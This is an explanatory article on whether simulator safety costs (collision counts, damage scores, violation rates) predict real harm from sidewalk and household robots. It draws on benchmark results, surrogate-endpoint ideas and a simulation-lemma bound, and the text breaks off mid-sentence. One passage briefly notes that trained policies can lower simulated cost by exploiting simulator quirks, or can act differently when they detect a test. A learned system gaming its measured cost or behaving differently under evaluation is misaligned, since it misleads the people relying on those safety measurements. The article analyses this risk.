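# When a simulated safety cost is a trustworthy stand-in for real-world harm

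## Simulators, cost signals and surrogate measures

Engineers train and test many robots and self-driving vehicles in simulators, computer programs that reproduce streets, obstacles and people well enough for the machine's control software to run in them. Many simulators also count unsafe events such as collisions. People tend to take a lower count as a sign that the machine will do less harm in the real world.

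Suppose a company runs delivery robots on city sidewalks and has two versions of the control software, A and B. Over the same 10,000 simulated trips, robots running A hit something 40 times and robots running B hit something 20 times. With no other evidence, B will probably hurt fewer people. How confident the company can be depends on what the simulator counted as a hit, how closely its physics and pedestrians resemble real ones, and which collisions B avoided.

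The control software is a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into an action, such as a speed and a steering angle. Reinforcement learning is a common way to train it. The policy acts, receives a score and shifts towards actions that score better. The simulator runs in a loop. On each pass, it draws the scene from the robot's camera, the policy picks an action, and the simulator calculates where everything will be a fraction of a second later. Each pass also produces a reward and a cost. The reward measures progress on the task, for example metres gained towards the customer's door. The cost measures safety, and typically stays at zero until the robot does something that the designers count as unsafe, such as touching an obstacle. A policy's simulated cost is the sum of the costs from each pass.

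*SidewalkBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator of this kind for sidewalk robots, built by researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles and the delivery company Coco Robotics. They ran nine navigation models through 330 short scenarios without pedestrians, 800 in which pedestrians queue, cross or signal the robot to stop, and 105 long routes. On the long routes, they counted collisions, lane departures and freezing on the spot as failures. The best model, OpenPilot, failed 0.68 times per 100 metres.

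### The constrained Markov decision process

Reward and cost pull against each other, since a robot that never leaves the depot never hits anyone. Researchers usually keep the two apart with a model that *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), like most of the field, takes from Altman's work of 1999: the constrained Markov decision process. Its ingredients are a set of states, a set of actions, the dynamics $p$ (the probability of each next state, given the present state and action), a reward $r$, a cost $c$, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that gives later steps less weight. In the version that As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, use, the task is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

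$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{p,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d.$$

In words: earn as much reward as possible on average, while keeping the average cost at or below a budget $d$.

The budget constrains only an average. If it is set at 0.1 collisions per trip, ignoring the discount, a policy that has one collision in every ten trips meets it. So does a policy that has ten collisions in one trip out of every hundred. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about single actions, noting that a policy can keep to its budget in expectation and still occasionally take an unsafe one. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the measure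 treats infrequent severe events as equal to frequent mild ones.

The average also depends on the dynamics. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the goal as keeping the expected cost under a threshold in the true dynamics, which the learner does not know. A policy that trains in a simulator is exposed only to the simulator's dynamics. Write $C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)$ for the expected cost there and $C_{\text{real}}(\pi)$ for the expected cost on the street. Training pushes down $C_{\text{sim}}$, but its effect on $C_{\text{real}}$ depends on the sim-to-real gap, the difference between how the simulator and the world respond to actions.

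The gap between simulation and reality can be wide enough that a policy meets its safety constraint in simulation but violates it in the real world. In one study, As and colleagues trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot. They first used domain randomisation, which means training over many simulators with varied physical parameters so that the policy tolerates differences in physical conditions. The resulting policies stayed within the cost budget in simulation but far exceeded it on both machines. A more cautious method, which adds to the cost wherever the simulators' predictions of the next state differ, stayed within the budget on both.

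### Why anyone counts violations in a simulator

A policy that learns by trial and error will make mistakes, and in a simulator those mistakes hurt nobody. Simulators are also fast. On one consumer graphics card, As and colleagues ran up to 200 million training steps in under an hour. Simulators can also repeat a test exactly. Liu and colleagues could test every model on the same hundred encounters with a pedestrian walking straight at the robot, which would be hard to arrange with volunteers.

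Harm can also be too rare to compare policies by counting injuries. Starship Technologies has 2,700 sidewalk delivery robots making 100,000 road crossings a day, according to estonia.ee's *Starship Technologies and Uber Eats launch autonomous delivery partnership*. In a hypothetical trial, a fleet of that size is split evenly between policy A, under which one crossing in ten million injures somebody, and policy B, which halves that risk. Injuries would occur on average every 200 days under A and every 400 days under B. A conventional statistical test needs roughly 70 injuries in all to have a good chance of telling such a halving from luck. Collecting them would take about 25 years, and both policies would be obsolete by then.

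Medical researchers have the same difficulty with survival, so they use surrogates, which are measures that stand in for the outcome people care about because they are quicker, cheaper or safer to observe. A trial of a heart drug may track patients' blood cholesterol for some months, where counting deaths would take years. Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, say the attractions of surrogates are smaller, quicker and less costly trials and earlier access to treatment.

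The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's glossary, the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), defines a surrogate endpoint as a substitute for a direct measure of how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". The surrogate is expected to predict the benefit to the patient but does not measure it. The glossary grades surrogates by the evidence behind them. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. A reasonably likely surrogate has a strong rationale in mechanism or epidemiology but too little clinical data. A validated surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical evidence that an effect on it predicts a specific benefit to patients. A simulated collision count would be a reasonably likely surrogate at best until someone compares it with injuries.

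### Violations and harm

A violation is an event that breaks a stated safety rule, in the simulator or in reality, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Harm is the injury, death or damage that the rule exists to prevent. Either can easily occur without the other, as two cases from Tallinn illustrate.

In April 2020 a delivery robot there struck the wheel of a turning bus, injuring no one. On 26 October 2026 another robot entered a crosswalk against a red light. *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (Daily Baltic, 2026) reports that the driver of an approaching bus braked sharply, standing passengers fell, and up to nine people were injured. *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn* (Loštšin, 2026) reports that the bus and the robot also collided. A counter of robot contacts would record one collision with a bus for each incident and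 omit the passengers' falls in 2026.

Robots from two companies smashed the glass of two Chicago bus shelters without injuring anyone, according to OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026). KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026) reports that a parking attendant in Arizona is suing Starship, alleging that one of its robots knocked her to the ground. If the allegation is true, this is the kind of harm that a collision count is best suited to capture.

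### Three claims about a simulator

Write $H(\pi)$ for the harm to expect from putting policy $\pi$ on the street. Somebody who calls a simulator accurate, or predictive, or validated, may have any of these in mind:

- The rates match. The policy has as many violations per trip in reality as in simulation: $C_{\text{sim}}(\pi) \approx C_{\text{real}}(\pi)$.
- The ranking is right. If $C_{\text{sim}}(B) < C_{\text{sim}}(A)$, then $C_{\text{real}}(B) < C_{\text{real}}(A)$.
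- Harm falls too. If $C_{\text{sim}}(B) < C_{\text{sim}}(A)$, then $H(B) < H(A)$, and ideally the size of the simulated reduction predicts the size of the real one.

The company choosing between two policies needs to know which one causes less harm. It does not need simulated collision rates to match real ones, because if the simulator undercounts every policy's collisions by a factor of ten, a policy with half the collisions in simulation still has half in the real world. But even perfectly matched rates and a correct ranking by collisions do not establish which policy causes less harm. Suppose A has 40 collisions and B has 20, both in simulation and on the street. Of A's 40, 30 are slow scrapes against bins and lamp posts that injure nobody, and 10 are with people, two of whom are hurt. B avoids 20 of the scrapes but still has all 10 collisions with people, so two people are still hurt.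 If B avoids scrapes by stopping whenever it is unsure, sometimes halfway over a crosswalk, and three bus passengers are hurt in falls as a result, B causes five injuries to A's two, even though it has half as many collisions.

Those numbers are invented, but a headline figure can hide a similar pattern in real results. OpenPilot had the lowest failure rate on the long routes in the tests of Liu and colleagues. It also failed every time in the scenario where the robot shares a crosswalk with pedestrians, while a rival with a worse overall rate, FlowPilot, got through in 13.6% of attempts. (A failure there can mean leaving the permitted area as well as hitting someone, so the gap does not translate directly into danger.)

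Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. To check that rates match, an engineer can run a single policy on real streets for long enough to count its violations, then compare the real rate with the simulated one. Liu and colleagues multiply 0.68 simulated failures per 100 metres by a typical delivery of 2,000 metres to project 13.6 human takeovers per trip. This projection assumes that real sidewalks produce failures at the simulated rate. They acknowledge that their real-world trials were small and that broad conclusions about transfer need more validation.

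Checking whether a simulator ranks policies correctly requires several policies, each tested both in the simulator and on real streets. *SidewalkBench* tested nine models and found that their relative performance was similar in computer-generated scenes and in scenes the researchers had scanned from real streets. It concludes that generated scenes are useful for judging how a model will do in deployment. That seems a little generous, because the scanned scenes also run inside the simulator, so the correlation is between two sets of simulated results.

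The claim about harm is the most demanding. It concerns changes: someone alters a policy, measures what the alteration does to the simulated cost, measures what it does to injuries, and repeats this for enough alterations to see whether one effect predicts the other. Biostatisticians have formal criteria for this, and Weir and Taylor describe separate measures for agreement between individual patients and agreement across whole trials. The closest thing in *SidewalkBench* is an experiment in which the researchers trained FlowPilot further on simulated data for its two weakest scenarios:

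| Scenario | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians on the crosswalk, simulated | 13.6% | 69.0% |
| Pedestrians on the crosswalk, real | 0% | 40.0% |
| Pedestrian gestures to stop, simulated | 0% | 49.0% |
| Pedestrian gestures to stop, real | 0% | 50.0% |

On the crosswalk, the simulated rate was too optimistic both before and after, but the improvement still carried over to the real world. A surrogate can work this way, predicting the direction of change even when its level is wrong. However, the real outcome measured here was completing a crossing or stopping for a pedestrian, not injuries, and two small comparisons cannot establish how far the next improvement will carry over.

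### From a lower count to less harm

Almost nobody has injury data on that scale, so inferring harm from simulated cost usually has to be done step by step, and any step can fail.

A simulated safety cost includes only the events its designers chose to count. *SidewalkBench* counts three failures on its long routes, and crossing on red is not one of them. A policy that crossed on red as the Tallinn robot did would incur no cost under such a tally until it came into contact with something.

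The simulated dynamics cover the physics, the camera images and the behaviour of everyone else on the street. According to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*, Starship attributed the Tallinn robot's misreading of the signal to night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the way the pedestrian and vehicle signals lined up. A simulator without that combination would have been very unlikely to produce the error. The pedestrians in *SidewalkBench* follow scripted rules, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation.

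The number of real violations depends on both the dynamics and exposure, which is how often the policy enters situations where a violation is possible. A benchmark may give each pedestrian behaviour a hundred scenarios, but in a city some behaviours are more common than others. After the crash, Starship routed its robots around the junction while it investigated. Such a detour lowers the number of violations there without improving the policy.

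Whether a violation leads to harm, and how much, depends largely on the circumstances, such as how fast the vehicles are moving, who is nearby, and whether passengers on a bus are standing. Two robots can break the same rule with very different results, from a scuffed wheel to nine injured passengers.

The way a policy responds to training and testing can disrupt every one of these links. Training can lower a simulated cost by making the policy drive more safely, but it can also do so by teaching the policy to exploit a quirk of the simulated physics or to adopt a habit that is dangerous in ways the cost does not measure. A policy that can distinguish a test from a real street may also behave differently in each. So even a relation between simulated cost and harm that was measured well on policies not trained against that cost may not hold once a policy is trained to reduce it.

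## What a simulator's cost signal counts and what it leaves out

To build a cost signal, designers choose an event to count, write a test that detects it from the simulator's state, add up the results over a run, and set a budget for the total. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a collection of simulated arenas for safe reinforcement learning, set a pattern that later benchmarks follow.

A Safety Gym robot drives to a goal, presses a button or pushes a box across a cluttered floor. It should stay out of marked danger zones, leave fragile vases alone, keep clear of pillars and moving objects, and press only the right button. Each of these rules is a yes-or-no check on where objects are and which ones are touching. Ray, Achiam and Amodei set the cost to 1 on any time step with an unsafe interaction of any kind, and to 0 otherwise, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.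 The experimenter chooses a limit on a run's total cost before training starts.

The total cost counts unsafe time steps. A robot that sits in a danger zone for 25 steps gets a total of 25, and so does a robot that knocks into 25 vases for one step each. If engineers reran the simulation with time steps half as long, the first robot would get 50 for the same stay.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a faster benchmark in the same tradition, mixes yes-or-no costs with graded ones. Breaking a speed limit costs 1 per step, however large the excess, as it does in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the successor to Safety Gym. Rising above a height limit costs more the higher the robot goes. *CRAX* calls a policy safe if its cost averages less than 25 per run over 128 test runs. A policy that speeds for 24 steps in every run is safe by that definition. Users can tighten or loosen this cost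 limit, partly to make a task harder or easier, and *CRAX* does not derive it from any estimate of tolerable harm.

### Counting damage

A cost can also come closer to harm than a contact count does. Balaji, Bahety and colleagues (2026), in *OopsieVerse*, give every object in a simulated home, and the robot itself, a health score that starts at 100 and falls to 0 as damage accumulates. For mechanical damage, their software splits the contact forces on each part of an object into the component along its acceleration, $F_\parallel$, which is large in a knock or a fall, and the rest, $F_\perp$, which is large when something squeezes or presses on it. It combines them into a load $\varepsilon = \alpha F_\parallel + \beta F_\perp$ and subtracts from the object's health, at each time step,

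$$d_{\text{mech}} = \Lambda \max(\varepsilon - \mathcal{E},\, 0).$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the load the part can take unharmed, and $\Lambda$ sets how fast damage builds up above that load. Suppose an egg has a threshold of 10 and a rate of 5, and a frying pan has a threshold of 500. A load of 30 for one time step takes 5 × (30 − 10) = 100 points off the egg, which destroys it, and leaves the pan undamaged. Similar formulas cover heat, cold and spilled liquid.

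Counting damage gives very different results from counting completed tasks. GR00T, an Nvidia model that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, opened a microwave door in 92% of runs, but did so without damaging anything in only 4%. A small trial on a real arm suggests that the damage score is related to unsafe behavior outside the simulator. Balaji and colleagues trained one policy on demonstrations that kept every object's health high and another on demonstrations from people who could not see the health scores. They then ran each policy 20 times on a real robot, in tasks that involved shelving a cereal box next to fragile objects and pouring water near a laptop. The first policy behaved unsafely in 15% of trials and the second in 75%.

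Someone still has to enter thresholds and rates by hand for each object, and Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas only approximate how things break, burn or short-circuit. If the egg's threshold is wrong, the damage score is wrong even when the simulated forces are perfect.

### Two tests for one collision

Even a collision needs a definition, and the choice can change the result more than switching to a different policy does. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested six published policies that steer a robot through indoor scenes by following written directions. Their benchmark, VLN-SAFE, runs in a simulator called Habitat, which does not model solid bodies bumping into each other. Habitat instead keeps a map of the floor area where the robot's body fits, the navigation mesh, and shortens any move that would leave it. If the robot starts at $p$, the policy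 orders it to $p^\star$ and the simulator puts it at $p'$, the step counts as a collision when

$$\|p'-p\|^2 + 10^{-5} < \|p^\star-p\|^2.$$

In words, the robot covered less ground than the policy ordered. The small constant is a margin that keeps negligible differences from counting.

By this test, between 38.5% and 56.8% of the runs that reached their destination included at least one collision, depending on the policy. Those figures come from the simulator's usual setting, sliding, in which a robot that drives into a wall at an angle glides along it. Pham and colleagues repeated the same runs with blocking, in which the simulator rejects the move and the robot stays roughly where it was. Results for three of the policies show how much the switch matters:

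| Policy | Setting | Runs that succeeded | Successes with a collision | Average share of a run's steps that were collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETP-R1 | sliding | 64.6% | 41.7% | 4.0% |
| ETP-R1 | blocking | 50.5% | 42.3% | 13.9% |
| OmniNav | sliding | 67.5% | 56.8% | 4.9% |
| OmniNav | blocking | 31.4% | 48.4% | 30.5% |
| CMA | sliding | 30.2% | 40.9% | 8.0% |
| CMA | blocking | 12.1% | 23.3% | 62.4% |

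With blocking, a smaller share of CMA's successful runs include a collision, but collisions make up a much larger share of its steps. CMA spends most of its steps pushing against obstacles, so most of the runs in which it hits something fail, and the few that succeed tend to be the ones without collisions. Under blocking, CMA also has a lower share of successes with a collision than ETP-R1, but its share of steps with a collision is more than four times as large. An engineer looking for the safer policy could therefore choose either one, depending on which measure the benchmark reported.

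The simulator's own collision flag counts a collision when the robot moves less far than the policy commanded. Some software does not expose this flag, so programmers use a displacement test instead, which counts a collision when the policy commands a step forward and the robot moves less than a tenth of a millimetre. If a robot commanded to move 25 cm meets a wall at a shallow angle and slides 20 cm along it, the flag counts a collision but the displacement test does not. For ETP-R1 with sliding enabled, the flag records collisions in 41.7% of successful runs and the displacement test in 6.4%. Pham and colleagues found that the displacement test detected no collision in 77.7% to 87.6% of the runs in which the flag had recorded contact. They recommend the displacement test for detecting a stuck robot.

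The result also depends on whether the signal counts collision steps or separate collisions. Pham and colleagues built a guard that vetoes forward moves likely to end in a collision and turns the robot away. With blocking, it cut CMA's collision steps by 98%, from 299.8 per run to 6.3. But the number of separate collisions, counting each unbroken string of collision steps as one, rose from 3.63 to 5.78, because the guard broke long pushes against a wall into several short touches. Whether that reduces harm depends on what the wall and the robot can withstand, and neither count includes force, speed or damage.

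Published numbers are hard to compare because papers often don't report whether the robot could slide. Of the papers Pham and colleagues surveyed that had standard results on these tasks, only three did.

### Exposure

A violation rate depends on both how carefully a policy acts and how often it acts at all, because a robot that touches nothing breaks nothing. *ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two for robot arms doing household chores. Its benchmark has 200 tasks in six families, such as picking a cup out of crowded tableware or closing a jar and then moving it. Each task comes with safety rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time, such as "the jar stays on the table until its lid is closed". A program checks the rules at every time step against measurable conditions. For example, a jar no longer counts as upright once it tilts by more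 than 30 degrees.

A run becomes engaged when the arm first touches an object that matters to the task, and violations count against the policy only from then on. Every run with a violation is therefore an engaged run, which gives the identity

$$\Pr(\text{violation}) = \Pr(\text{engaged}) \times \Pr(\text{violation} \mid \text{engaged}).$$

Peng and colleagues measured each part for several general-purpose policies, before and after they fine-tuned them, meaning trained them further, on demonstrations that completed the tasks without breaking a rule. Two of the policies, π0.5 and SmolVLA, came out as follows (the products match to within a tenth of a point or so, since each figure is an average over three repeats):

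| Policy | Engaged | Violations among engaged runs | Violations among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, before | 41.3% | 54.0% | 22.3% |
| π0.5, after | 83.7% | 20.9% | 17.5% |
| SmolVLA, before | 33.0% | 51.2% | 16.8% |
| SmolVLA, after | 88.7% | 42.1% | 37.3% |

Before fine-tuning, π0.5 engaged in about 41% of runs and broke a rule in 54% of those, or about 22% of all runs. Afterwards it engaged in about 84% of runs and broke a rule in 21% of those, which lowered its overall violation rate to about 18%. SmolVLA also broke a rule in a smaller share of the runs where it engaged, down from 51% to 42%, but it engaged nearly three times as often, so its overall violation rate more than doubled. If it had engaged only as often as before, that rate would have dropped to about 14%.

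A robot that does nothing scores as perfectly safe under these rules. The untrained SmolVLA broke no rules in 83% of runs but completed no tasks, and in four-fifths of those violation-free runs it never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues therefore also report how often a policy finishes the task without breaking a rule. The delivery company choosing between two sidewalk robots needs a similar combined measure.

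The violation rate among engaged runs still depends on which tasks a policy engages in. In the crowded-tableware family, no policy ever registered a violation, before or after fine-tuning. Either the test rarely detects trouble in those scenes, or the arms were careful there, which seems odd given how often the same policies toppled or dropped things elsewhere. Fine-tuning made both policies touch the tableware far more often, which added many violation-free engaged runs to their averages. When that family is excluded from the outcome counts that Peng and colleagues published, π0.5's violation rate among engaged runs still falls by half after fine-tuning, from 61% to 29%, but SmolVLA's falls only from 61% (101 of 165) to 58% (224 of 388). Most of SmolVLA's apparent improvement came from a larger share of its engaged runs being in the tableware scenes, where the test found no violations.

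The same arithmetic applies outside the simulator. After fine-tuning, π0.5 violated a rule in about 3% of engaged runs where it had to put a lid on a container before moving it, and in about 45% of those where it had to clean a dish and pour food into it. The same policy would therefore violate rules much more often in a household that mostly wants dishes cleaned than in one that mostly wants lids put on. To predict a real rate, an engineer would have to weight the rate for each kind of task by how often the robot will face it.

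### Severity

Ray and colleagues defend giving unsafe events equal costs and adding them up by arguing that equal sums typically correspond to equal amounts of risk. That is reasonable when the events are about equally bad, as they may be in an arena of identical vases, but not when one is much worse than the rest. In ManiGuard, a jar that leans 31 degrees and a jar that smashes on the floor each count as one unsafe run. Peng and colleagues define a separate rate for irreversible violations such as spilling a liquid, but they have not yet marked any rule as irreversible, so they report no figures for it.

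The obvious fix is to weight events by severity. Suppose that over a thousand trips policy A scrapes 30 bins, while policy B scrapes 9 bins and hits one pedestrian. Counting all events equally favours B, by 10 to 30. If a bin counts 1 and a pedestrian counts $w$, B's cost is $9 + w$, and A becomes the safer policy once $w$ exceeds 21. Most people would put $w$ far above 21, so the ranking here is fairly clear. It would be in doubt if the choice were between a hard knock to a parked car and a light brush against a cyclist. Setting the weights would then require evidence about real injuries and repair bills, which the simulated cost was meant to make unnecessary.

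A constrained Markov decision process can have several costs, each with its own limit, and Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of unsafe object. With separate limits, a designer could allow a few scrapes and almost no contact with people, without deciding how many scrapes are as bad as hitting one pedestrian. In their experiments, Ray and colleagues combined all the costs into one, with a single limit.

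Eckel and colleagues propose using duration as a sign of severity. For each run, they find the longest unbroken string of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the run. They take the largest such value in each batch of training runs and average over batches:

$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_{D\sim\pi}\Big[\max_{\tau\in D} \frac{d^{\max}_\tau}{l_\tau}\Big],$$

where $D$ is a batch, $\tau$ a run in it, $d^{\max}_\tau$ its longest string of unsafe steps and $l_\tau$ its length. The letters stand for expected maximum consecutive cost steps. Eckel and colleagues illustrate it with two paths past a forbidden zone that have similar total costs. One cuts deep into the zone and stays there for 8 steps in a row, while the other skirts the edge and never spends more than 3 in a row inside. In one of their test tasks, two training methods had the same average cost, 0.11 per step, but scored 0.20 and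 0.50 on the new metric in the last third of training. The ordinary cost rate hid the fact that one of them was producing much longer violations.

Duration is only a rough guide to harm, though. A robot that leans gently on a sofa for 20 steps scores worse than one that hits a child at full speed and bounces off. A policy that breaks the rule efficiently can also score well. One training method in the same study produced policies that drove straight through the forbidden zone by the shortest route. It had the lowest EMCC of the five methods in the last third of training, although its finished policies averaged 9.4 unsafe steps per run against a budget of 5. Eckel and colleagues advise reading the metric together with the total cost, which reveals this problem. They also designed the metric to compare how safely methods explore during training, so a good score is weak evidence about the finished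 policy. The metric takes the worst run in each batch, so the two methods that collected ten runs at a time had more chances to record a bad one than a method that collects one.

### Harms with no test

Safety Gym's designers deliberately left some harms out of the cost signal. In one of the easier tasks, a vase stands among the danger zones, but the robot hitting it adds nothing to the cost, so a policy could knock it over in every run and still get a perfect safety score.

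In other cases, the gap comes from how designers divide requirements between a task's goal and its safety rules. In one family of ManiGuard tasks, the robot must wipe a dirty container with a sponge before pouring food into it. The safety rules for these tasks forbid only touching or dropping the food. Cleaning the container is part of the goal, so a robot that pours food into a dirty container fails the task but still counts as safe. Peng and colleagues say that a safe verdict means only that the run broke none of the rules they had encoded.

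A simulator may also not track the quantity a test needs. Balaji and colleagues built their damage score for two simulators, only one of which tracks temperature and liquids. The other includes a task to turn on a stove. GR00T completed this task without registering damage in only 8% of runs, and even that figure covers only mechanical damage, since nothing in that simulator can burn. Both simulators assign health scores to objects and the robot, so neither would record a burn to a person. Similarly, VLN-SAFE's collision test depends on the navigation mesh, so it cannot detect contact with a moving person or with any object missing from the mesh.

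Ray and colleagues anticipated the objection that hand-written costs leave out harms. They argue that designers can learn a cost from human judgements, as others learn rewards, and that a rule such as "do not physically strike a human" should transfer between tasks more easily than a reward does. This would help with the vase and the dirty dish, which a person watching the run would notice immediately, but not with the stove, because people can label only what the simulator shows them. If the simulator doesn't model temperature, they would see an arm rest on a lit burner and come away unmarked.

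## When simulated violations bound real violations

Even if the cost signal counts every event that matters, a policy can commit more violations in the real world than in the simulator, because the real world responds differently to its actions. As and colleagues prove a limit on how many more by applying a result from reinforcement-learning theory called the simulation lemma.

### Deriving the bound

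We first consider a single simulator. Let $\hat p$ be its dynamics, meaning its probabilities for each next state, and let $p^\star$ be the real dynamics. The policy $\pi$, the cost $c$, the discount factor $\gamma$ and the starting states are the same in both. Let $V(s)$ be the expected discounted cost of following $\pi$ in reality from state $s$ onwards.

Now imagine trips that begin in the simulator and switch to the real street after $t$ steps. Switching at once gives the real cost, $C_{\text{real}}$, and never switching gives the simulated cost, $C_{\text{sim}}$. Delaying the switch by one step changes only whether state $t+1$ comes from the simulator or from the street. The expected cost therefore changes by

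$$\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t)\sim\hat p,\pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p}V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p^\star}V(s')\Big].$$

Adding up these changes over every $t$ gives exactly $C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-C_{\text{real}}(\pi)$.

The difference in brackets depends on how far apart the two sets of predictions are, which As and colleagues measure with the Wasserstein distance, $D_W$. If each prediction is a pile of sand, with more sand where the next state is likelier, $D_W$ is the smallest average distance the sand must move to turn one pile into the other. If the robot ends up exactly 2.00 metres along the sidewalk in the simulator and exactly 2.01 metres along it on the real street, the distance is 0.01. If the robot can end up in either of the same two spots, a metre apart, but one of them has a 60% chance in the simulator and a 70% chance on the street, a tenth of the sand has to move one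 metre, so the distance is 0.1.

The derivation also needs a limit on how sensitive future cost is to the state. Let $L$ be a number such that moving the robot by a distance $x$ never changes $V$ by more than $Lx$. Each grain of sand then changes the expected cost by at most $L$ times the distance it travels, so the difference in brackets is at most $L\,D_W(\hat p,p^\star)(s_t,a_t)$. The weights $\gamma^{t+1}$ add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which gives

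$$C_{\text{real}}(\pi)\;\le\;C_{\text{sim}}(\pi)+\frac{\gamma L}{1-\gamma}\,\bar D(\pi).$$

Here $\bar D(\pi)$ is the average mismatch over the states and actions the policy visits in the simulator, with earlier steps weighted more heavily. With many simulators, $C_{\text{sim}}$ and $\bar D$ are averages over all of them.

Suppose the state is just the robot's position in metres. Moving the robot by a metre changes its future cost by at most 1, so $L=1$, and the simulator misplaces it by an average of a centimetre per step, so $\bar D=0.01$. At a discount of 0.9, the extra term is 9 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.09. A policy with a simulated cost of 4.5 then has a real cost of at most 4.59, which is within a budget of 5. At a discount of 0.99, the extra term is 99 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.99. The upper bound on the real cost is then 5.49, so a simulated cost of 4.5 no longer guarantees that the policy meets the budget.

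The discount factor sets how many future steps the cost effectively covers, roughly ten at 0.9 and a hundred at 0.99. A delivery may last thousands of steps, but raising the discount factor to 0.999 would make the extra term 9.99, twice the budget.

A sensitivity of 1 is also generous. Many simulated costs are yes-no checks. If moving the robot one centimetre turns a clean pass into a collision that costs 1, then $L$ is at least 100. At a discount of 0.9, the extra term becomes 9, while a policy that breaks a rule on every step has a total cost of only 10.

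Nobody can estimate $L$ or the mismatch without data from the real machine, so As and colleagues do not compute the bound for their own robots. The formula still helps show where problems come from. Because $\bar D$ covers only what the policy visits, a simulator can model ice badly and still give a good bound for a policy that never drives on it.

### What the bound leaves open

The bound uses the same cost function $c$ in simulation and in the real world, so it covers only errors in the simulator's dynamics. If $c$ ignores heat, it assigns zero cost to a robot arm resting on a lit burner in both settings, and the bound holds even though the real burner damages the arm.

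Even a well-chosen cost can be hard to measure the same way in simulation and in the real world. As and colleagues picked costs they could measure in both. Their four-legged robot's cost depended on joint angles, which its sensors measure reliably, and a motion-capture system tracked their race car. A sidewalk simulator has the exact position of every pedestrian's foot, but the company's record of real contacts depends on bumpers, cameras and complaints.

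The bound also assumes that the starting states are the same in simulation and reality, so it does not correct for a benchmark with too few trips past schools. It further assumes that the policy responds to the true state. According to its maker, the robot that crossed on red in Tallinn had misread the signal at night. A policy that works from camera images can act differently in the same physical situation if the simulated image looks different from the real one, and a bound on differences in dynamics does not cover that.

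Ranking two policies is harder than checking one against a budget. The derivation limits the gap between simulated and real cost in both directions, so each policy's real cost could lie above or below its simulated cost by up to its own extra term, $g$. B is certain to have a lower real cost than A only if

$$C_{\text{sim}}(A)-C_{\text{sim}}(B)\;>\;g(A)+g(B).$$

With extra terms of 0.99 each, the simulated costs must differ by more than 1.98. If A scores 4.5, B has to score below 2.52, which is a large gap to require before trusting the simulator's ranking. A smaller gap may still give the right ranking, because a simulator that underestimates both policies' costs by the same amount keeps them in the correct order. Some researchers have correlated simulated and real scores to find out how often that happens.

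### Why domain randomisation can fail

Domain randomisation is meant to compensate for an inaccurate simulator. Engineers rarely know the friction of a pavement or the exact strength of a motor, so they vary both across simulators. The usual version keeps the policy's average cost across all the simulators under the budget.

A policy can meet a safety budget on average across simulators and still exceed it on a real street. If its safety cost is 2 in half of the simulators and 8 in the other half, the average is 5, which meets a budget of 5. But if the real street resembles the simulators with the higher cost, the real cost will be about 8.

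As and colleagues also construct a case in which averaging is not to blame, and in which training fails however close the simulators are to reality. A robot makes one choice, bold or cautious, and then stays for ever in one of two states. In the busy state it collects a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every step, and in the quiet state it collects neither. Suppose that in every simulator the bold action leads to the busy state 60% of the time and the cautious action 50%, while in reality the figures are 70% and 60%. At a discount of 0.9, ending up in the busy state costs 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9, so the expected costs are:

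| Action | Simulated cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bold | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Cautious | 4.5 | 5.4 |

Let the budget be 5.4. Training picks the bold action, which earns more reward and just meets the budget in every simulator. In reality the bold action exceeds the budget, and the cautious action would have met it.

The bound is exact here. The mismatch is 0.1 on the first step and zero afterwards, and the first step has a tenth of the weight, so $\bar D=0.01$. From arrival onwards, the busy state costs 10 and the quiet state costs nothing. The states are one unit apart, so $L=10$. The extra term is therefore 9 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.9, which equals the amount by which each action's real cost exceeds its simulated cost. The simulated costs also rank the two actions correctly, but the bound does not guarantee this, because the simulated difference of 0.9 is smaller than the sum of the two extra terms,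 1.8.

Drawing the simulators from a wider range does not always help. In a simulated race-car task, As and colleagues varied a throttle parameter that controls how fast the car can go. They widened its range from 0.4–0.6 in stages to 0.1–0.9, and the resulting policies still broke the constraint in the test simulator.

### Penalising disagreement

SPiDR, As and colleagues' method, keeps the randomised simulators but changes the cost. In its ideal form, it would add a penalty to the cost at every step, equal to the mismatch between simulator and reality multiplied by $\gamma L/(1-\gamma)$. Any policy that met the budget in simulation with this penalty included would also meet it in reality, by the bound above.

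Since nobody knows the mismatch, SPiDR estimates it from how much the simulators disagree with each other. At each step, it gives the same state and action to $n$ simulators with different parameters, and each returns a next state. It takes the variance of each component of those next states, such as a position or a speed, and adds the variances up to get $\upsilon(s,a)$. The policy then trains on the cost

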